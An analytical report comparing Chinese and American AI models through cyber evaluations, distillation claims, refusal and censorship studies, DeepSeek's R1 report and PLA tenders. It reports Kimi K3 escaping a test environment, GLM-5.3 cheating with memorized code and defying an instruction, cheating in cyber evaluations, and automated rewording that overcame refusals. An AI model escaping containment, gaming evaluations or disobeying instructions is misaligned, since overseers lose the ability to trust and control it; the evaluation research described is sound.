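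TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence. That made a fuller test possible, and UK AISI had said it would run Kimi K3 through the same tests as other open models once the weights were out. No such test appeared among the posts that UK AISI listed in late November. The institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August but still described the release of the weights as a future event. There is therefore no basis for saying that government tests of the weights confirmed or contradicted the July results.

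The Straits Times reported in *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* that Kimi K3 got out of a test environment built by UK AISI while the American company Frontier Security was testing it.

### Z.ai's GLM-5.2

CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 much more thoroughly, because the model's weights were public from its release on 16 June. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It used a compressed version, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers, and checked that the compression hadn't noticeably reduced performance.

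CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of four months.

Z.ai had presented GLM-5.2 as roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding, but on PortBench it solved 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 44% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Z.ai published no hacking results to compare with CAISI's.

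GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, such as those for help with sabotage. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve similar skills without a stated criminal purpose. The model evidently reacts to how a request is worded. As a result, refusals did not lower CAISI's capability scores.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, the model matched American models from four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulations than short tasks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

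The British results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also depend on the kind of task. V4 Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best American models for hacking. Open models had trailed by six to ten months in UK AISI's tests during most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed, at least on the short tasks.

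### GLM-5.3 and the committees' claim

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee relies heavily on this model. The report says the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

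The committees' main evidence comes from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then five months old. GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, so its figures aren't enough evidence on their own. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity and estimated its lag at around four months.

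Epoch AI's estimate was higher. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined cyber benchmarks into an index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The estimates can be compared.

| Model | Source | Abilities covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
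| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The committees are right that defenders shouldn't count on six months. CAISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are both below that. But Epoch AI's estimate still supports a lead of six months or slightly more, and the committees' own example implies five months. The table also doesn't show the gap closing between the two GLM models. CAISI put both about four months behind in cybersecurity, so Z.ai improved about as fast as the American developers did over the summer.

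A model that matched Mythos Preview in September could still trail the best American models available by then. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times, although the tests weren't identical.

The claim applies only to hacking. CAISI's overall lags were eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six months for GLM-5.2, and none of these tests supports extending the shorter figure to other military or intelligence uses. Within cybersecurity, the committees worry mostly about how long defenders have to prepare, and a month or two matters. An organisation that needs six months to repair its systems will not finish in time if a similar model becomes downloadable after four.

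### Models that nobody outside can test

CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares the best publicly released models from each country. Developers in both countries may have stronger unreleased models, and some, such as Tencent with Hy4, reduce the hacking abilities of the models they release. The lag between public models may therefore differ from the lag between laboratories. If Chinese developers release their models sooner after training than American developers do, the lag by release date will also be shorter than the lag in what the companies know how to build.

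### When testers get too little or too much out of a model

A model's score also depends on how well the testers use it. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai that asked it to explain its answer and state how confident it was. Without this prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI knew about the prompt because Z.ai had published it, but there is no such published advice for most tasks.

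The same is true of computing budgets and of the software that lets a model use tools. CAISI gave all models the same basic agent software and limited how much text they could process, to make the comparison fair. But the same conditions may not suit every model equally well, and CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like these. UK AISI says its setup likely slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

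If poor instructions halved a model's odds of success, its score on CAISI's scale would drop by about 120 points, which at 57 points a month would add about two months to the lag. Better instructions would usually help the American models too, so the effect on the lag depends on which models lose more from poor instructions.

Z.ai's own work shows how much additional training can improve a base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company states that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from the later stage of training. The two models were announced two months apart. CAISI's July report may have measured GLM-5.2 accurately, but it was a poor guide to what somebody could do with the underlying weights by August. Few outsiders have Z.ai's skill and computing power, though.

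This also limits what the July test of Kimi K3 can show. The test measured how the hosted model performed with a fixed budget and the testers' instructions. With the weights, a tester could run the full set of hacking tasks, and an attacker could train the model specifically for hacking. Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks is therefore better evidence of what the model can do as Moonshot released it than of what it could do after others modify it.

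Tests can also overstate ability. Irregular examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that the company's testers had planted in open-source code. The model had seen much of that code in training, and memorized code played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original version can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memorized code is stored in the weights. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly output code from memory after Irregular told it not to.

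American models also use remembered code. Irregular saw closed models do so, and UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Remembered code therefore doesn't necessarily favour Chinese models in a comparison, but it means that a high score for finding flaws in well-known software may not carry over to a company's private code. Weak instructions lower scores and remembered answers raise them, and an estimate of how many months Chinese models lag doesn't show the size of either effect.

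### Distillation and the developer's own ability

A test score measures a model's performance, regardless of how the developer achieved it. Governments often also want to know how good the developer's researchers are and how they would do if the United States restricted their access to chips and American models. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, makes that much harder to judge, because a company can use it to produce a strong model even if it couldn't have invented the methods behind it.

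In September 2026, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee report that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees also object to American data-labelling companies supplying training data to Chinese developers.

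Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, reportedly in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use distillation, often to make small models from their own large ones, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, and the officials' defence doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

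The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Capability tests can't settle this, because Chinese models would approach American scores some months after each American release whether they relied mainly on distillation or Chinese researchers worked out the methods themselves.

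Individual accusations of distillation are often weak. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. Graphistry had tested GLM-5.2 on security investigations, where it did about as well as leading American models. Either distillation or competent independent work would produce similar performance.

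Weak results also don't show whether a Chinese model was distilled from American ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models so clearly on ExploitBench. This could be because American services block many requests for attack code, so a company copying their answers would collect little of it. But Moonshot may just as easily have put less effort into hacking than into general programming.

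GLM-5.3's hacking abilities may be better evidence of a Chinese developer's own capacity. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Z.ai would have had difficulty collecting many of its answers. Yet four or five months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. Z.ai could still have learned a good deal from other American models. Checking this would require Z.ai's training records or the American companies' logs of users' requests to their models.

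Whether an attacker's model learned from an American one matters little to a bank defending its network, since the attack works equally well either way. But it does matter for predicting the next model. If Chinese developers depended on large-scale copying and American companies managed to block it, the lag should grow over the following releases. If the lag stayed at four to eight months despite the block, that would be much stronger evidence of independent ability than any single score.

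## What refusals can say about the Chinese state

Some researchers hope to learn from a Chinese model's answers what the Chinese government fears, which is a more ambitious goal than measuring the model's capabilities. The title of a September 2026 paper by Menglin Liu, Yao Yu, Tong Wu and Ge Shi, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, sums up the idea. Chinese law holds companies responsible for what their models write, so a model's refusals might show what the state considers dangerous.

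The paper builds on research into Chinese social media by King, Pan and Roberts. They found in 2013 that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together for a protest or other collective action. An authoritarian government can learn from complaints, such as those about a corrupt local official, but an organised crowd can threaten it. Liu and colleagues asked whether language models make the same distinction.

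### Swapping the country

The team tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the main experiment, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful. In one prompt, the citizen asks for help organising a protest in Xi'an and Suzhou against the Chinese government's press-registration policy. A second prompt has the same wording but moves the protest to Tokyo and Osaka and makes the policy Japan's, and a third uses two invented cities.

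The citizen supports the policy in half of the prompts and opposes it in the other half. Half of the prompts ask for help organising other people, and the rest ask for help writing something alone, such as an essay for a newspaper. There are 216 prompts covering 18 policies, and the team ran them in English on all ten models and in Chinese on the four Chinese ones. French results appear only in a separate test of 144 requests, in which a program repeatedly reworded any request a model refused.

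| | Prediction | Result in English |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Chinese models' extra refusals are mainly political | 18.4 points in the expected direction, not significant |
| H2 | Chinese models refuse more when the same request concerns China | 86% for China, 24% for foreign countries, 28.5% for invented places |
| H3 | They refuse organising more than expressing an opinion, even in support of the government | 60% against 33% |
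| H4 | They also refuse criticism that organises nobody | 42% |
| H5 | Rewording overcomes many refusals, and stricter models aren't harder to get around | Rewording overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals |

The results did not support H1. The Chinese models refused 89% of the political requests in that test and the American ones 65%, but the Chinese models also refused more of the other harmful requests (100% against 94%). Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, 17 produce a difference at least as large. The difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini. The test also suited this purpose poorly, because its political requests asked for help with things like rigging elections or persecuting an ethnic group, and a model that refuses those isn't repeating Chinese censorship.

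### Refusing to write an essay

The country swap is much better evidence, because general caution can't explain a difference between prompts that are identical except for the place names and the government. But the American models also refused more often when the request was about China, declining 23% of those requests and almost none about anywhere else. The paper's totals help narrow down which requests were responsible.

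| Request, in English | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| Organise people in China | 87–100% | 44–45% |
| Write alone about a Chinese policy | 72–85% | About 1% |
| Organise people elsewhere | 40–46% | Under 1% |
| Write alone about a policy elsewhere | 6–13% | Under 1% |

The ranges follow from the counts. For example, the Chinese models refused 248 of 288 requests about China. Only 144 of those requests asked for help organising people, so at least 104 of the refusals were of requests from someone who only wanted to write.

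The American models refused nearly half of the requests to organise people in China, even though China's rules don't bind their developers. The models may have learned that organising a protest there can get someone arrested. Some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same cause, so the protest results alone are weak evidence of state influence. The essay results are stronger evidence, because the American models almost always helped with the essays and the Chinese models usually didn't.

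The essay refusals don't fit the theory about collective action very well, though. The Chinese models refused at least 32 of the 72 requests for help with writing in support of a Chinese government policy, yet Beijing probably doesn't fear citizens who write to newspapers to praise its pension reform. The theory also implies that organising should make the most difference when the request concerns China. Compared with writing alone, organising raised refusals by at most 28 points for China and by at least 27 points elsewhere. However, the models already refused so many essays about China that there was little room for a larger increase.

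The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 points in English to 18 in Chinese, or to 32 if evasive, partly helpful answers count as refusals. If refusals reflected the state's fears, one would expect a larger gap in Chinese, since the state has more reason to worry about what people in China read. The Chinese figures are preliminary because they rest on the judgments of two AI reviewers, and nobody had yet resolved the disagreements between them. People checked a sample of 480 English answers and largely agreed with the AI reviewers.

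### When a model stops refusing

Counting refusals also misses reframing, in which a model answers but repeats the government's account. Yang and colleagues' August 2026 study of models that describe images found models calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a "vocational skills education and training center" and the flag of the Republic of China "a flag of Taiwan Province". The study's 21,708 answers come from nine models, four of them successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

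| Model | Refused | Reframed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Someone counting only refusals would conclude that Qwen3-VL-8B was the least censored of the four models, although it reframed its answers more than four times as often as the first model. Software that looks for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals in the study but only 4.6% of the reframed answers.

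How the question is asked matters as well. When the team named a person or event in the prompt, the nine models reframed 36.5% of their answers and refused 25%. When the team instead asked for a description of a photograph of the same subject, the models reframed 9.8% and refused 1.4%. A low rate may just mean poor recognition, because a model that doesn't recognise the person in a photograph has nothing to reframe.

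Reframing is harder to measure than refusal. Three human experts agreed with one another on only 65% of their judgments about it, compared with 97% for refusals. The AI judge that produced the figures in the table missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered reframed, so the true rates are probably higher. A second AI judge also found a steep rise in reframing across the Qwen generations. But four models from one company can't establish a general trend. The models also differ in size, the last has a new design, and refusals rose again in that generation.

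A Chinese national standard, translated into English by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), gives companies a reason to reframe answers rather than refuse questions. Under the standard, a service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. Companies must also keep at least 500 test questions that their models should not refuse, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. If a company must answer such questions without harming the "national image", the easiest way is to train the model to give the official account. Fewer refusals may therefore mean only that companies have become better at following the rules.

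### From the state's priorities to a written rule

A researcher who infers the state's priorities from a refusal has to assume that officials put those priorities into rules, that the company understood the rules as officials meant them, that training taught the model the company's interpretation, and that the refusal reflects this training. At each step, something else could have produced the same refusal.

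The state's rules follow its priorities fairly closely. CSET interprets the standard for generative AI as reflecting the leadership's concern that these tools may produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The standard lists 31 risks, from subversion to the disclosure of trade secrets, and requires at least 200 blocked keywords for each political risk but only 100 for each kind of discrimination. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. Anyone can therefore learn from the published text, without questioning a chatbot, that the authorities worry about collective action.

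Companies as well as the leadership shaped the standard. Alibaba's cloud division, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft it, so it presumably reflects in part what companies thought they could manage. Many of the risks it covers would also worry developers anywhere. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions based on the Chinese requirements. Five of the 11 foreign models met the Chinese threshold, and Claude 4.5 gave acceptable answers slightly more often (98.3%) than Qwen3 (98.0%). The Chinese models' advantage was largest on questions about China's constitution and "core socialist values", so a refusal on those subjects is better evidence of state influence than a refusal to insult an ethnic group.

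### From the rule to the company's version

The standard names no events, people or dates. Each company draws up its own list of at least 10,000 keywords, updates it weekly, and has good reason to include too much. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that developers test their own models, but regulators run further tests before approving a service, and provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. The 2024 draft required models to refuse more than 95% of the questions on a company's refusal list. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to aim for at least 97%.

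This kind of caution could explain the refusals to write in support of the government, since a company risks much less by blocking a harmless essay than by letting a forbidden sentence through. It may also explain why Z.ai's GLM 5 rejected a question about a Thai energy company's annual report in Spörer's test. But CSET doubts how closely companies will follow the standards while they are rushing out new models, so a frank answer doesn't prove that officials are unconcerned about the subject.

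The four Chinese companies in Liu and colleagues' experiment interpreted the same rules very differently. Doubao refused 61% of requests about foreign countries, while the other three refused 11–13%. A request to organise people raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 percentage points, Qwen's by 42 and Kimi's by 19, but lowered DeepSeek's by two. A researcher who tested only one model could therefore conclude either that Beijing is preoccupied with collective action or that there is no sign of this, depending on the model.

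When the team asked the models in Chinese to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. The refusals therefore don't come from an inability to tell criticism from organising. Doubao refused even to classify most requests about organising political activity in China.

### From the company's version to the answer

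A model may also refuse because it lacks the facts, as may have happened with Pan and Xu's questions about little-known protests. Under the standard, companies are to reject any data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", so state rules may have caused some of the gaps in the training text.

A model can also learn to refuse from another model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that R1's avoidance of sensitive subjects carries over to models trained on its answers. A developer in Europe could therefore release a model that avoids the same subjects even though no Chinese rule applied to it. General safety training may also produce such refusals if it makes a model more likely to refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request.

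Refusals also depend on how a request is worded. After a program reworded the requests they had first refused, the Chinese models fulfilled 74.5% of them in English, 66% in Chinese and 60% in French. GPT-4o fulfilled 81% in English, so weak refusals aren't unique to Chinese models. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by the services' filters as refusals.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

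Liu and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They say their experiment can't identify the effect of Chinese regulation, or separate companies' caution from the effects of safety training and training data. Other comparisons could help do so.

| Rival explanation | Useful comparison | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| General caution | The same request about another country | Chinese models refuse far more when it concerns China |
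| Concern for the user's safety | The same request to foreign developers' models | Could explain some refusals to organise protests, but not the refusals to write essays |
| One company's excess caution | Several developers under the same rule | All four react to China, but only three to organising |
| Censored training text | One model before and after its training as an assistant | Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China only afterwards |
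| Habits copied from another model | One base model with and without training on the other model's answers | R1's avoidance spread to smaller models |

Comparing China with other governments would also be useful. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about political figures, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, as one would expect if their developers worried mainly about the domestic audience, whereas DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan did not clearly refuse more questions about Chinese politicians than about others. These results are a reason not to assume that every model protects its home government in the same way.

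The most informative comparison would follow one developer before and after a rule changed. The Qwen models nearly allow this comparison, because reframing tripled between the January and September 2025 releases and the authorities issued the national standard that April. But the standard was based on a technical document from February 2024, so Alibaba may have known what to expect long before the standard was issued. Alibaba also changed much else about the models between the two releases.

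Sudden changes would be easier to interpret. Suppose a minister falls from favour and within a week the services of Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all stop answering questions about him, while American models and older downloaded copies of the Chinese ones still answer. General caution, old training text and copied habits could hardly explain that. The companies would almost certainly have reacted to the same event or instruction, and researchers abroad could have discovered a sensitive subject that isn't on any public list. Refusals are valuable for this purpose because companies submit their keyword lists to the authorities but don't publish them.

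Even so, researchers couldn't tell whether officials had ordered the silence or the companies had guessed what officials wanted. They also couldn't tell whether the officials feared unrest, wanted to protect a colleague or hadn't yet agreed on what to say.

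## Technical reports, laws and military tenders as evidence

A chatbot's silence can't show whether an official ordered it, but officials, companies and military units put many of their plans and decisions in writing. These documents cover subjects on which a model's outputs are unreliable evidence, such as how it was trained and who has installed it, because the model has no record of either.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

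DeepSeek's report on R1 is unusually detailed. The company released a first version in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025).

DeepSeek began with the base model V3-Base and trained it on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical result. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The program rewarded answers that were correct and in the required format, and the training algorithm compared each answer with the rest of its group:

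advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

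An expanded version of the report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), states that this training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start of training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek made R1 in several further stages. Guo and colleagues report scores for three intermediate models, Dev1 to Dev3, which DeepSeek did not release.

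| Test (score in %) | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The later training stages mostly made R1 a better assistant, and left it slightly worse than R1-Zero at the science questions. Nobody could have reconstructed this sequence by talking to the finished model.

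The table doesn't show how the models answered political questions at each stage, but the report describes safety training that may have affected their answers. DeepSeek trained a separate model to judge safety, using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under the company's guidelines. DeepSeek used rewards for safety and helpfulness only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because a model trained on such rewards for too long may learn to exploit their flaws. R1-Zero never received these rewards, and its weights are public, so researchers can put the same political questions to it and to R1. If only R1 avoids them, it probably learned to do so in the later stages. Researchers can't count how many of the 106,000 prompts concerned Chinese politics, because DeepSeek released only samples of its data.

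### Checking the size and the cost

Outsiders can check some of DeepSeek's figures against the model files it has released for download. The company says that V3 has 671 billion parameters and that R1 has the same base. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calculates the size of the experts from the dimensions in the model's configuration file. There are 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert has three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. Multiplying these gives about 653 billion parameters for the experts alone, which fits the company's total.

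The cost is harder to verify. The supplement to the Nature paper put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. The $294,000 works out to only $574 per chip, so it must be the price of using the chips rather than buying them. A newcomer without the chips or the base model could not build R1 for that sum.

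The published figures for V3, the base model, are at least physically plausible. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the training, so each chip would have had to average about 330 trillion operations per second, well within an H800's rated speed. This calculation can't show how many experiments DeepSeek ran beforehand or what they cost.

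A congressional committee learned more from the records of Nvidia, DeepSeek's supplier. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote in a letter that Nvidia's staff gave DeepSeek extensive technical help in 2024, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*. He also wrote that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner and that there was no public sign of military use at the time. The records also contain the figure of 2.788 million hours, but Nvidia's staff may have taken it from DeepSeek.

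### What the reviewers drew out

Nature's reviewers persuaded DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to explain more about its data and safety, according to Scientific American. In the supplement, DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately including such answers in the last part of this first training phase.

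This would explain why a DeepSeek model might call itself ChatGPT even if the company did not deliberately distill ChatGPT. But it is the company's own account, and outsiders would need the training data to confirm it.

Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and as better when R1 is combined with DeepSeek's "risk control system". People who download R1 get the model without that system. The paper warns that users can trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives, and that further training could weaken the protections of any public model. Its supplement includes the prompt for DeepSeek's risk review, a part of the system around the model that API users normally can't see.

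Peer review is a limited check on a company. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models, but that questions remained. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, whose writer published a critique, objects to the limited safety evaluations and calls for structured documentation of training data and independent audits. Audits would be more useful than documentation, because reviewers can ask a company to describe its data but cannot ensure that the description is complete.

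### The model inside Composer 2

Text that a company didn't mean to publish can reveal even more. In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without saying that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user found an internal model name that pointed to Kimi, and Anysphere then confirmed the connection.

The internal name and the company's confirmation of it are much stronger evidence of what Composer 2 is than the model's own answer would be. The name came from the software that delivered the model, and the company had no reason to confirm it falsely. But this method depends on the developer making a mistake. If Anysphere had renamed the model throughout its software, outsiders would have had to rely on similarities in behaviour.

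### Reading official policy

It matters who wrote a Chinese policy document. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee quotes two Chinese texts about open models. In one, the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In the other, researchers at a state academy describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning foreign users would find it hard to leave.

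The committees cite both texts as evidence of a plan to make other countries dependent on China. The State Council's text is a government instruction and good evidence that Beijing wants influence through open models. The academy's text is an interpretation by a few researchers and doesn't prove that officials chose open models to trap foreign customers.

Neither text shows whether the policy works. To assess that, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, looks at how widely people use the models. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. This shows wide adoption, but developers could have chosen Qwen because it was good and free, whatever Beijing intended.

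### What the Chinese military asked for

The committees also searched the purchasing records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that a PLA notice dated 10 July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a facility where personnel practise on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In October 2024, the PLA had asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where it could adapt them. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.

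The committees also cite a project that called for running four developers' models on an isolated network. A model on such a network has to run from a local copy of its weights, so the developer might not know about the project. A tender that names a company's open model is therefore weak evidence that the company works with the military.

The committees report that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed.

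The July notice resembles one from March 2025 that McFaul and Bresnick describe in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In the earlier notice, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models", and it used the same two phrases about attack and penetration. The military may have advertised one project twice, or the second unit may have copied the first one's wording. A count of notices would treat them as two projects in either case.

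The best independent evidence on such requests comes from CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The team used keywords and an OpenAI model to find the requests in a larger collection of purchasing documents, and used the same model to translate them. They then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

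They define AI broadly, including autonomous vehicles, specialised chips and data labelling, so not all of the 9,000 requests are for language models. They didn't count requests by technique or purpose, because many were too vague or covered several.

Individual requests are often very specific. One was for a "fake sample library" of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, for making deepfakes. Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. A third was for a language model to monitor the internet for early signs of infectious disease. Researchers could not have learned about these plans from a chatbot's outputs. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the military is probably experimenting, because most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away.

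### From a request to a working system

A tender shows that a military unit wants something, but it doesn't show that anyone supplied it or that it worked.

| Document | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy plan | An official aim | Whether any unit acts on it |
| Tender | What a unit wants to buy | Whether a supplier delivers it |
| Award notice | Which supplier the unit chose | Whether the product works and who uses it |
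| Paper by military researchers | What its authors tried or proposed | Whether commanders adopted it |

Probasco and colleagues state that they have no information on whether the military adopted the systems or how well they performed. McFaul and Bresnick go further in their article on chip exports, writing that their findings show the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". But their examples are requests, which don't establish deployment. They wrote the article ahead of a congressional debate and argue for tighter controls, though they also acknowledge that procurement documents can't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

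CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines notices of 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. There were more than three times as many requests as awards, but this does not show that the other projects failed, because the military may not have published every award.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of purchasing documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. The purchasing platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny share of the total, although most of the other notices presumably have nothing to do with AI. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

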